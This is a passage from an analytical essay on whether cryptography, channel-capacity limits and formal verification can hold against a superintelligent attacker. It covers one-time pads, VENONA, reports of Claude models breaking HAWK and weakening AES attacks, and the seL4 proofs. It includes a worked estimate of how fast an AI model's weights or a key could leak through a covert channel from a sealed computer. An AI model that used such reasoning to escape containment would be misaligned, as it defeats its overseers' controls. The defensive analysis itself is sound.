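The two probabilities are equal if P(E | M), the chance that message M produces ciphertext E, is the same for every message. In a one-time pad for n letters, the only key that turns a given M into a given E is the difference between them. The sender picks that key with probability 1/26ⁿ, whatever M is, so P(E | M) is the same for every message and the two probabilities are equal, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

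Perfect secrecy does not stop an attacker from guessing. Someone who thought LEAVE was 90 per cent likely before seeing EVMRL will still think so afterwards, and will probably be right. A more intelligent attacker may guess better from other evidence, such as lorries outside an embassy. So V(k) can rise with intelligence even here, and the pad ensures only that the ciphertext gives no help. If the message is random, like a password chosen with dice, there is no other evidence to use and the attacker's chance stays at 1/26ⁿ. The length of a message may also reveal something, and so may the fact that somebody sent it. Shannon suggested hiding that fact by transmitting an enciphered blank when there was nothing to say.

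No cipher design, however clever, can give perfect secrecy for arbitrary messages with a key shorter than the message. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not read them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. With perfect secrecy, any message must be able to produce every one of those ciphertexts, and it needs a different key for each. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages, so the key must be at least as long as the message. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte in perfect secrecy must first share a terabyte of key by some other safe route.

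With a shorter key, the ciphertext starts to reveal the message. Shannon shows this with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and enciphered a passage beginning in the middle of the word "increases". After one letter, the correct reading had a probability of 3 per cent. After four letters it had reached 37 per cent, while a wrong reading, PERN, had 63 per cent. After five letters, only the correct reading, CREAS, was left.

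Identifying a longer key takes more text, but not much more. Shannon estimated the redundancy of English, the part that can be predicted from the rest of the text, at about 2.3 bits per letter. Dividing the key length by this figure gives roughly the amount of encrypted text needed to narrow the possible keys to one, which is about 55 letters for a 128-bit key. A longer message in English encrypted with AES-128 therefore contains enough information to identify its key, and only the work of finding that key protects it.

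### Forged messages

A one-time pad does not stop an attacker from changing a message. Suppose an attacker has guessed that the ciphertext EVMRL stands for LEAVE. Without needing to learn the key, the attacker can add the difference between ENTER and LEAVE to the ciphertext and send the result, XEFAY, in its place. The receiver's pad decrypts XEFAY to ENTER.

Authentication codes prevent this, and some of them have a fixed ceiling on the chance of forgery. In one simple design, the sender and receiver agree on a large prime number p and share two secret random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1. The sender turns the message into a number m smaller than p and attaches the tag

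t = am + b,

keeping only the remainder after division by p. The receiver does the same sum and rejects a message whose tag does not match.

An attacker who sees m and t knows that b = t − am, but every value of a remains possible and equally likely. To forge another message m′, the attacker must supply the tag t + a(m′ − m). Each of the p possible values of a gives a different tag, so the chance of choosing the right one is exactly 1/p, however intelligent the attacker is. If p is 2¹²⁷ − 1, that chance is less than 1 in 10³⁸. Even with a million attempts, it stays below 1 in 10³².

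Unlike a one-time pad, this kind of key can be much shorter than the message. A related code divides a long message into L blocks and still uses only two secret numbers, a and b, and the chance of forgery rises to only about L/p. But the sender must choose new numbers for each message, because using the same a and b twice gives the attacker two equations in two unknowns, which are easy to solve.

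### VENONA

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake with its one-time pads in the Second World War. Its clerks turned secret telegrams into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad. According to *The Venona Story*, Robert Benson's history for the US National Security Agency, the centre that made the pads apparently used some pages more than once. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, thinks the pressure of war probably caused this as German armies approached Moscow. The Soviets distributed the duplicates so carefully that their own clerks did not notice.

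Using a key twice is dangerous because subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key. Suppose a clerk uses TRMWH for both LEAVE and NORTH, and sends EVMRL and GFDPO. Subtracting the first ciphertext from the second leaves 2, 10, 17, 24, 3, which is also the difference between the two messages. An analyst who guesses LEAVE for the first message can add these numbers to it and get NORTH. Guessing ENTER gives GXKCU, so that guess is probably wrong. The analyst can therefore test a guess about one message by checking whether the other becomes readable, which is impossible with a single ciphertext.

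American codebreakers began work on the telegrams in February 1943, in a project later called VENONA, and translated about 3,000 of them before it closed in 1980. Their work helped expose the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg. They could read 49 per cent of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow in 1944, 15 per cent of those from 1943, and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. Benson attributes the low figure for 1942 to the small number of duplicated pages in that year's messages. The KGB used the same codebook in 1942 and 1943, so a harder codebook cannot explain the difference between those years.

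Skill mattered greatly where the Soviets had reused a page. Even a page used twice did not guarantee success, as Hatch notes, and the analysts had to invent new statistical methods. Skill made no difference to passages enciphered with a page used only once, which the translations mark "unrecoverable" and which remained so after 37 years of work. In the notation of the first section, the ceiling inside the model, c, had not changed, but the chance e(k) that an assumption would fail had risen because of a decision at the plant that made the pads.

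### How fast information can cross a barrier

A barrier that leaks may still limit how fast the information gets out. Ralph Hartley showed in 1928 that the amount a signal can carry grows with its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses, and with the time available. Shannon worked out the effect of noise in 1948. For a signal of power S, in random noise of power N that is spread evenly across a bandwidth of B hertz, the capacity in bits per second is

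C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

With suitable coding, a sender can transmit at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, and make errors as rare as they like. No coding can make errors arbitrarily rare at a rate above C, so better ideas about coding cannot raise the limit.

Suppose the only way out of a sealed computer is a faint signal with a bandwidth of 100 hertz and a hundredth of the power of the noise around it. Its capacity is 100 × log₂(1.01), or about 1.4 bits per second. At that rate, copying out a terabyte, which might be the stored contents of a large AI model, would take about 177,000 years, but copying out a 256-bit key would take three minutes.

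The same ceiling therefore protects a large file very well but a small secret hardly at all. It also limits the number of bits sent, but not how useful they are. An intelligent sender would compress the terabyte or pick out the most useful page, and a single bit is enough to tell an accomplice to begin. The defender also has to be sure of the physical quantities in the formula. If the attacker found a way to make the signal a hundred times stronger, the capacity would rise to 100 bits per second.

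### Could unknown physics remove these limits?

A superintelligence's attack might rely on physical laws that people haven't discovered, just as the air conditioner in Yudkowsky's example relies on laws unknown in the eleventh century.

The security proof for the one-time pad is arithmetic about probabilities, so no discovery about nature can change it. A discovery could only undermine the assumptions that the key is random and that the attacker has not seen it. For example, some devices make random keys from quantum events that current theory treats as unpredictable. A deeper theory that predicted those events would let an attacker work out the keys.

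The physical limits are more open to revision, but overturning them would take a very large discovery. Under relativity, a signal faster than light would arrive before it was sent according to some observers, and two such signals could carry a message into the sender's own past. Particle accelerators have pushed protons to within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light, and extra energy only brings them closer to it. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would over 730 kilometres, but the error came mainly from a badly connected cable.

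Conservation of energy has survived a more serious challenge. By the 1920s, physicists had found that some radioactive decays seemed to release less energy than the law required, and Niels Bohr was willing to consider that the law held only on average. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle was carrying off the difference. Experimenters detected this particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956.

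Beating Landauer's limit would mean turning heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a small being that did this by opening a door for fast molecules and closing it to slow ones. The usual explanation for why this would fail is that the being has to remember what it sees, and clearing its memory takes at least as much energy as the sorting gains.

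Physicists have since measured the heat released by erasing a bit. The first experiment, in 2012, used a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two neighbouring positions, representing 0 and 1. The experimenters lowered the barrier between the positions, moved the bead to the same position regardless of where it had started, and calculated the heat from its path. The heat approached kT ln 2 only when they did this very slowly, as *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests with tiny magnets, a single atom and a vibrating mechanical device. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment that erased a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy on average. This is consistent with the theory, because the simple formula assumes two states of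 equal size, and in this memory one state had more room than the other.

These tests cannot show that the laws hold everywhere, but any new theory would have to agree with the current laws wherever experimenters have already checked them. A small departure from the linear equations of quantum mechanics, for example, would matter because theorists have shown that an ideal computer could use it to search exponentially faster than Grover's algorithm. Experimenters have looked for such a departure and found none.

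Past surprises have overturned calculations more often than conservation laws. Lord Kelvin argued in the nineteenth century that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. He was right about conservation of energy but did not know about nuclear fusion. A new source of energy would help less with a conventional search for a 256-bit key. Even if the attacker could turn matter entirely into energy, according to E = mc², the search would use up about 19 million stars as massive as the Sun.

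Grover's algorithm was a greater surprise to anyone who judged security by the number of possible keys. It relied on laws that physicists had known for about seventy years. It disproved the assumption that a search must test keys one at a time, which hardly anyone had recognized as an assumption.

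## Encryption that rests on hard mathematical problems

Grover's algorithm uses a cipher only to test whether a key is correct. An attacker can also study the cipher's mathematics. Unlike the one-time pad, AES is safe only if no practical shortcut lets an attacker skip most of the keys.

Encryption that rests on hard mathematical problems aims for computational security. The threat model limits the attacker to some amount of computing, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ operations, and the defender hopes that no method within that limit has more than a tiny chance of breaking the cipher. If the defender is right, the cipher has a ceiling that greater intelligence cannot overcome. If a better method exists but nobody has found it, the ceiling is only apparent, and a more intelligent attacker may find the method. Nobody knows which is true for any cipher that protects everyday internet traffic.

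### One-way functions

Multiplying 1,009 by 1,013 takes a minute on paper and gives 1,022,117. Finding the two factors from 1,022,117 alone takes much longer. RSA, which websites have used since the 1990s, relies on the same imbalance with prime numbers of about 300 digits each. Multiplying large primes is a candidate for a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to calculate and hard to reverse.

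The exact definition concerns random inputs. Let x be a random string of n bits. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³), while every polynomial-time algorithm A satisfies

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/nᶜ

for every c, once n is large enough. A doesn't have to recover x itself, because any input with the same output counts as a success. Like the definition of a ceiling, this one covers every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of.

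A secure cipher with a short key supplies a one-way function, which takes the key as input and outputs the ciphertext of a fixed long message. Anyone who could reverse this function could find a key that fits the message and ciphertext. Such ciphers can therefore be secure only if one-way functions exist. Theorists have also proved the converse, that any one-way function is enough to build a secure cipher for two people who share a short key.

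### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A computer can check a key quickly, so if P = NP, it could also find one in polynomial time, and one-way functions could not exist. A proof that some function is one-way would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which mathematicians have failed to do since the question was posed in 1971.

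Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for SAT fails on some formulas, which makes SAT hard in the worst case, but those formulas might be rare. A cipher needs average-case hardness, because its users choose keys at random and nearly all of those keys have to be safe. An algorithm that recovered 999,999 keys in every million would be compatible with P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, describes the same gap in an interview that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, saying that programs solve SAT fairly well in practice but that he knew of no method significantly faster than 2ⁿ steps for the worst formulas.

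In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman designed a cipher based on the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which in the worst case is as hard as any problem in NP. The receiver had to be able to decrypt, so the cipher started from an easy list and disguised it. In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the cipher by finding a fast way to remove the disguise, without making any progress on the general problem.

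These definitions also describe what happens as n grows, but AES keys have a fixed length. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast but would be useless to an attacker. So even P = NP would harm encryption only if someone could solve the problems efficiently enough, as Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When*. A useful theorem about AES-128 would have to show that any circuit that finds the key needs an astronomical number of logic gates. For comparable explicit problems, the best lower bounds proved for unrestricted circuits are a few gates per bit of input.

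Cryptographers therefore rely on weaker evidence. They may prove that breaking a cipher would also solve a well-known problem, then point out that many able people have failed to solve it. Factoring had a similar record of failed attempts in 1994, when Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers in polynomial time. The same algorithm would defeat the elliptic-curve systems that have largely replaced RSA for setting up keys. In 2016 NIST began a public competition to choose "post-quantum" replacements.

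Several conjectures with long records of this kind were challenged in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had disproved it. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a nearly identical proof within hours. Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Williams and two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine OpenAI's proof but warned that their involvement did not certify it. In November, *Monotone Local Search with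 Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still described both results as claims.

The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, and the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Some of the other results from that month have very little practical effect. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes a method for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. It takes about n^1.9992 steps, where theorists had conjectured that no method could do much better than n². For a list of a trillion numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 2 per cent of the work.

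### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, showed how quickly a record of failed attacks can stop being good evidence of security. It used elliptic curves and maps between them called isogenies. Each user's secret was a long path of isogenies from one public curve to another. Finding that path from the two curves alone still looks hard. But two users had to combine their paths to agree on a shared key, so each also published where their path sent certain points.

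In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points to apply a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The theorem let them test whether a guess at a small part of the path was right. A combination lock with ten digits has ten billion settings, but if it clicks at every correct digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. SIKE failed in a similar way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that breaking it takes an hour on a laptop.

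The basic design was eleven years old by then, and NIST had advanced SIKE to another round of review earlier that month. The theorem was even older, so the attack had been possible all along. It required somebody who knew both subjects well enough to connect them, and a system trained on the whole mathematical literature would probably be good at that.

### HAWK

HAWK was a later candidate for digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. It used a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of steps that can be combined to reach every point of the grid. On graph paper, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis, and so do (5, 7) and (2, 3), but the second pair makes the grid's layout much harder to see. HAWK's public key describes the ordinary whole-number grid using an awkward basis like the second pair, and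 the private key lets its owner convert this back to the simple basis. Finding the match between two descriptions of the same lattice is called the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

By 2026, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack by Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. The attack uses an automorphism, a symmetry that moves a lattice onto itself, as a quarter-turn does to a square grid. Mythos worked out how to find a suitable automorphism efficiently. Earlier researchers had proved that this would make HAWK easier to attack, but they hadn't determined whether an attacker could do it.

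The attack roughly halves the bits of security, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ operations to break would take about 2⁶⁴. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers set as a challenge, Anthropic reports that the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures for two HAWK-256 challenges. The larger keys that HAWK's designers proposed for real use remain impractical to break.

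Doubling HAWK's key size would have restored the lost security. But its main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement. As Qtonic Quantum points out, they had known of the attack since June, so they had spent weeks checking it.

Mythos took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify the attack. The person in charge had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about organising the work, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work.

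A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical method. Two independent attacks suggest that the reviewers had missed something fairly easy to find. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took a similar view on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, where he was concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of familiar tools. Evidently, it was possible to do a good deal better than the human reviewers had.

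### Seven rounds of AES

Mythos made less progress against AES. AES-128 scrambles a block of data in ten rounds, each of which substitutes and mixes the bytes and adds key material. Researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. They could already break seven rounds with less work than trying every key, and Mythos made the best such attack, from 2013, 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack belongs to a family called meet-in-the-middle. Suppose somebody encrypts a message twice, with two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2¹¹² attempts. An attacker who knows the message can instead encrypt it under every possible first key and store the results in a table, then decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key and look for a match. That takes about 2⁵⁷ steps and a very large table. The earlier attack on AES was more elaborate, and one stage had to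 look up 256 values because the attacker didn't know which was right. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but other improvements recovered much of that time.

Nobody could carry out this attack, because the attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Even at the Bitcoin network's speed of 2⁶⁹ operations per second, this would take about 2,200 years. Green adds that the attacker would then need 2⁸⁹ operations, and that nobody can be sure of the speed-up without running the attack. Like earlier attacks, this one also reaches only seven rounds, and the full cipher has three more.

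In early runs, Mythos gave up on finding an attack, with messages to the effect that nothing easy remained to be found in the world's most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Mythos then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, which told it to keep to the target and aim for something worth publishing but contained no mathematics. The attack it eventually found also cost about $100,000. The model's initial reluctance suggests caution in treating failed attempts as evidence that a problem is hard, since the problem's reputation may discourage people from trying seriously.

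Mythos found and refined the method in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

In other tests, Mythos turned theoretical attacks on weakened ciphers into practical ones. It broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, within hours on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed about 2⁸⁶ steps. Mythos also broke 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128. Neither attack breaks the full cipher. To measure such abilities more systematically, Anthropic worked with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of many ciphers that other researchers can use to test language models.

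### The lattice papers of November 2026

HAWK was only a candidate, but NIST had adopted two other lattice systems as standards in 2024, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely largely on a problem called learning with errors.

Suppose the secret is a = 3 and b = 5, and every sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The secret satisfies the equations 2a + 7b = 7 and 4a + b = 0, and anyone who sees them can solve for a and b. If the owner changes each result by 1 and publishes 8 and 16 instead of 7 and 0, solving the equations gives the wrong numbers, 4 and 0. With enough additional equations, 3 and 5 would be the only values that fit them all closely. When there are hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a fast way to find those values.

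In an unstructured version of the problem, the equations' coefficients are all random. ML-KEM's equations come in blocks of 256, and a single list of 256 numbers determines each block. Its rows repeat the list in shifted positions, with some signs changed. This structure makes the system faster and reduces the data users must exchange. Setting up a key with ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version, takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve system, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). FrodoKEM, an unstructured system of similar strength, needs roughly 31,000 bytes.

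On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the block size. This is faster growth than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

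An algorithm of this kind can be much faster for large n but much slower at the sizes people use. In the invented example below, an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²).

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack is faster than the old one only in cases where neither is practical. Strengthening the standards also makes the new algorithm slower. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more blocks and keep n at 256, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* explains. The algorithm's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the number of blocks, according to an update by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

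The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its own statement the same day. Anthropic had shown the results to several of its members two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the scale of the attack on the current standards as "galactic", far beyond earlier attacks that were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. A copy of NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the requirement as "21000" qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. This is almost certainly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with the superscript lost, because the article adds that the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical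 way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would take at least a 302-digit number of operations, which matches 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The other three papers raised confidence in unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says they relate different lattice problems to one another and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, and no better conventional attack on either structured or unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, though it expects improvements to the attack on structured ones. It is not yet known whether those improvements will make it easier to break keys of the size people use.

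Two other papers from the same months bear on unstructured lattices. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm that GPT-5.6 Sol found in July for a problem closely related to learning with errors. The algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of quantum samples, but known methods of converting learning with errors into this problem supply only a polynomial number. Closing that gap would threaten unstructured systems too. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives conventional algorithms for families of problems behind several lattice systems, including FrodoKEM. Their running times are subexponential because the exponent contains n divided by ln ln n. That divisor is about 1.8 when n is 512 and only 2.6 when n is a million, and the paper claims no loss of security at current key sizes.

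### How much the surviving standards prove

People drew opposite conclusions from the November papers. The head of one cryptocurrency firm called them a "nothingburger" (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). Aaronson, writing just before their release in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), saw a huge development in cryptanalysis but not an imminent danger. He noted that later researchers often improve the constants that make a new algorithm impractical. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST would not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and he never got a fully satisfying answer.

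The case for alarm is that language models are improving quickly. Anthropic claims that within one year they went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed. But no publicly known attack breaks full AES or the lattice standards at the sizes people use. RSA has also held up against conventional computers. An Anthropic engineer factored an 896-bit RSA number in September with Claude's help and up to 2,048 graphics processors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits, and websites generally use at least 2,048 bits.

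Suppose an observer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that ML-KEM had a practical weakness that current models could find, and that Anthropic's search had a 50 per cent chance of finding such a weakness if it existed. After the search failed, the observer should lower the first estimate to about 5 per cent. The failed search is only weak evidence of what a far more capable attacker could find. Outsiders also can't be sure that laboratories or governments publish everything they find. Aaronson had heard rumours of more dangerous results, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss.

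The successful attacks, however, all exploited structure that the designers had included to make the system work or run faster. SIKE's users published extra points, HAWK's lattice had a usable symmetry, and ML-KEM's equations repeat their coefficients. Green gives a reason to expect more attacks of this kind on public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret. It needs a function that is hard to reverse for everyone except the holder of a "trapdoor", and people have found only a handful of mathematical objects that provide such a function. Shared-key ciphers such as AES need no trapdoor, so their designers can make the scrambling as messy as they like. Green doubts that many more hours of machine intelligence would untangle it without entirely new techniques.

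This makes AES a better candidate for a true ceiling than ML-KEM, and unstructured lattices better candidates than structured ones. The ranking is still a judgement about where shortcuts are likely, and proving it would require solving problems that complexity theorists have failed to solve for half a century.

### Larger margins, hybrids and replaceable algorithms

Defenders can't prove that an algorithm is safe, so they plan for some of their algorithms to fail. One precaution is a larger security margin, and CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. A larger margin works well against gradual progress in attacks. If an attack halves the bits of security, a 256-bit cipher is still as strong as a 128-bit one was supposed to be. A larger margin would not have saved SIKE, because the attack on it was so fast that reasonable increases in key size made little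 difference.

Another precaution is a hybrid, which combines two systems so that an attacker has to break both. Two computers can set up one key with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then mix the two to produce the key they use. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, uses such hybrids. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the hybrid would have a 1 per cent chance of failing. But the failures may not be independent, since a more capable attacker is more likely to break each system. A large quantum computer would also break the elliptic curve, which would leave ML-KEM as the only protection. CIRG therefore wants more standards that rely on different kinds of mathematics.

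Defenders can also build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. This helps most with signatures, because a website can adopt a new signature system before anyone forges a signature under the old one. It can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded and is storing until they can be read. Defenders also need to learn of a break in time to replace the algorithm. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers weeks of warning, which an enemy would not have done.

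The risk from recorded messages is also a reason to leave RSA and elliptic curves without waiting for better mathematics. Breaking either would take a far less powerful quantum computer than the new attack on ML-KEM would. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November on how AI-assisted optimisation could further reduce the requirements for breaking RSA. US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030.

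Some protection might remain even if every known public-key problem became easy to solve. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world he named Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Shared-key ciphers and signatures would still work there, because designers can build both from one-way functions alone. NIST has already standardised one signature system, SLH-DSA, that relies only on hash functions, which scramble data without any trapdoor. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* confirms that the November attack does not affect SLH-DSA. But in Minicrypt, two people who wanted to talk privately over the internet would first have to share a secret key by some other route, such as a courier or a meeting.

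## Programs with a mathematical proof of correctness

Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, but attackers rarely target the cipher because it is usually easier to find a mistake in a program that handles the message before encryption or after decryption. Defenders can sometimes prove that such a program has no mistakes of a particular kind by using formal verification, which produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

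### How one proof covers every attack

Suppose a program stores messages in a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, and keeps a count c of the messages it holds. The command "add" writes a message to slot c and raises c by 1. The command "remove" lowers c by 1. If a user could add an eleventh message, the program would write it where slot 10 would be, overwriting whatever the computer stores next to the table. Mistakes of this kind are called buffer overflows, and attackers have used them for decades to take over programs.

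The specification is that the program never writes outside slots 0 to 9. To meet it, the programmer makes "add" refuse when c is 10. Testing cannot show that this is enough, because even a hundred commands can come in 2¹⁰⁰ different orders, or about 10³⁰. A proof can use an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that no command can make false. The programmer has to prove that

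- the invariant holds when the program starts,
- if it holds before a command, it also holds afterwards, and
- while it holds, no command writes outside the table.

A suitable invariant is 0 ≤ c ≤ 10. It holds at the start, when c is 0. "Add" acts only when c is 9 or less, so it writes to a real slot and leaves c at 10 or less. But "remove" can lower c from 0 to −1, and the next "add" would then write to slot −1. The proof fails at this step, which reveals a bug the programmer had missed. If "remove" does nothing when c is 0, the proof succeeds, and no sequence of commands, however long, can cause a bad write.

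An attacker who can only send commands now has V(k) = 0 for every k. The proof covers command sequences that only a superintelligence would think of, even though the programmer never had to imagine an attack.

Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check reliably. Programmers therefore write these proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks each step against the rules of logic. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it is extremely hard. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a complete checker for one formal language, Metamath, takes only 300 lines of code. The checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a defender can accept a proof from a stranger or an enemy.

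The trusted computing base is everything the proof relies on but does not verify. It normally includes the checker, the processor, and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor. In the example, the proof assumes that the memory holding c keeps the number the program stored there.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can expose everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which does as little as possible and leaves jobs such as running a printer to ordinary programs. In their paper *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as their specification requires. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

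The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The most abstract description sets out what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. The next adds the data structures and algorithms, and the last is the C program. The team then proved that each of the lower two does only what the one above it permits, a relationship called refinement. Many properties proved about the most abstract description therefore also hold for the program. About 80 per cent of the properties the team proved concerned invariants, such as the rule that if one item in a doubly linked list points to another, the other points back.

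seL4's developers have since proved, for some types of processor, that the machine instructions match the C program, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. They have also proved three security theorems. An application running on the kernel cannot change data without permission (integrity), interfere with another application's access to resources (availability), or learn another application's information without permission (confidentiality).

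*seL4 and capability kernels*, a set of unofficial notes, puts the work of verifying seL4 at about 21 person-years and 400,000 lines of proof, or roughly 40 lines of proof for each line of program. Mainstream kernels such as Linux have tens of millions of lines of code.

The developers say that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. Small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it. Independent researchers spent six years of processor time generating test programs for CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. They found none that CompCert translated wrongly, although every other compiler they tested made such errors.

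The seL4 project reported its own record, but its proofs are public. That record is better evidence than the record of failed attacks on AES, because the proof shows why the attacks fail and applies to attackers who have not yet tried.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still have to trust. The version for ARM processors has about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proofs assume that this code is correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that nobody has tampered with it. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs therefore apply only if there are no such devices or they behave properly. The confidentiality theorem covers only the channels in the model, and the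 developers know of others, such as timing.

A specification can also be wrong. The developers still test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they meant. In the message-table example, a program that refused every command would meet the specification because it would never write outside the table.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's claim

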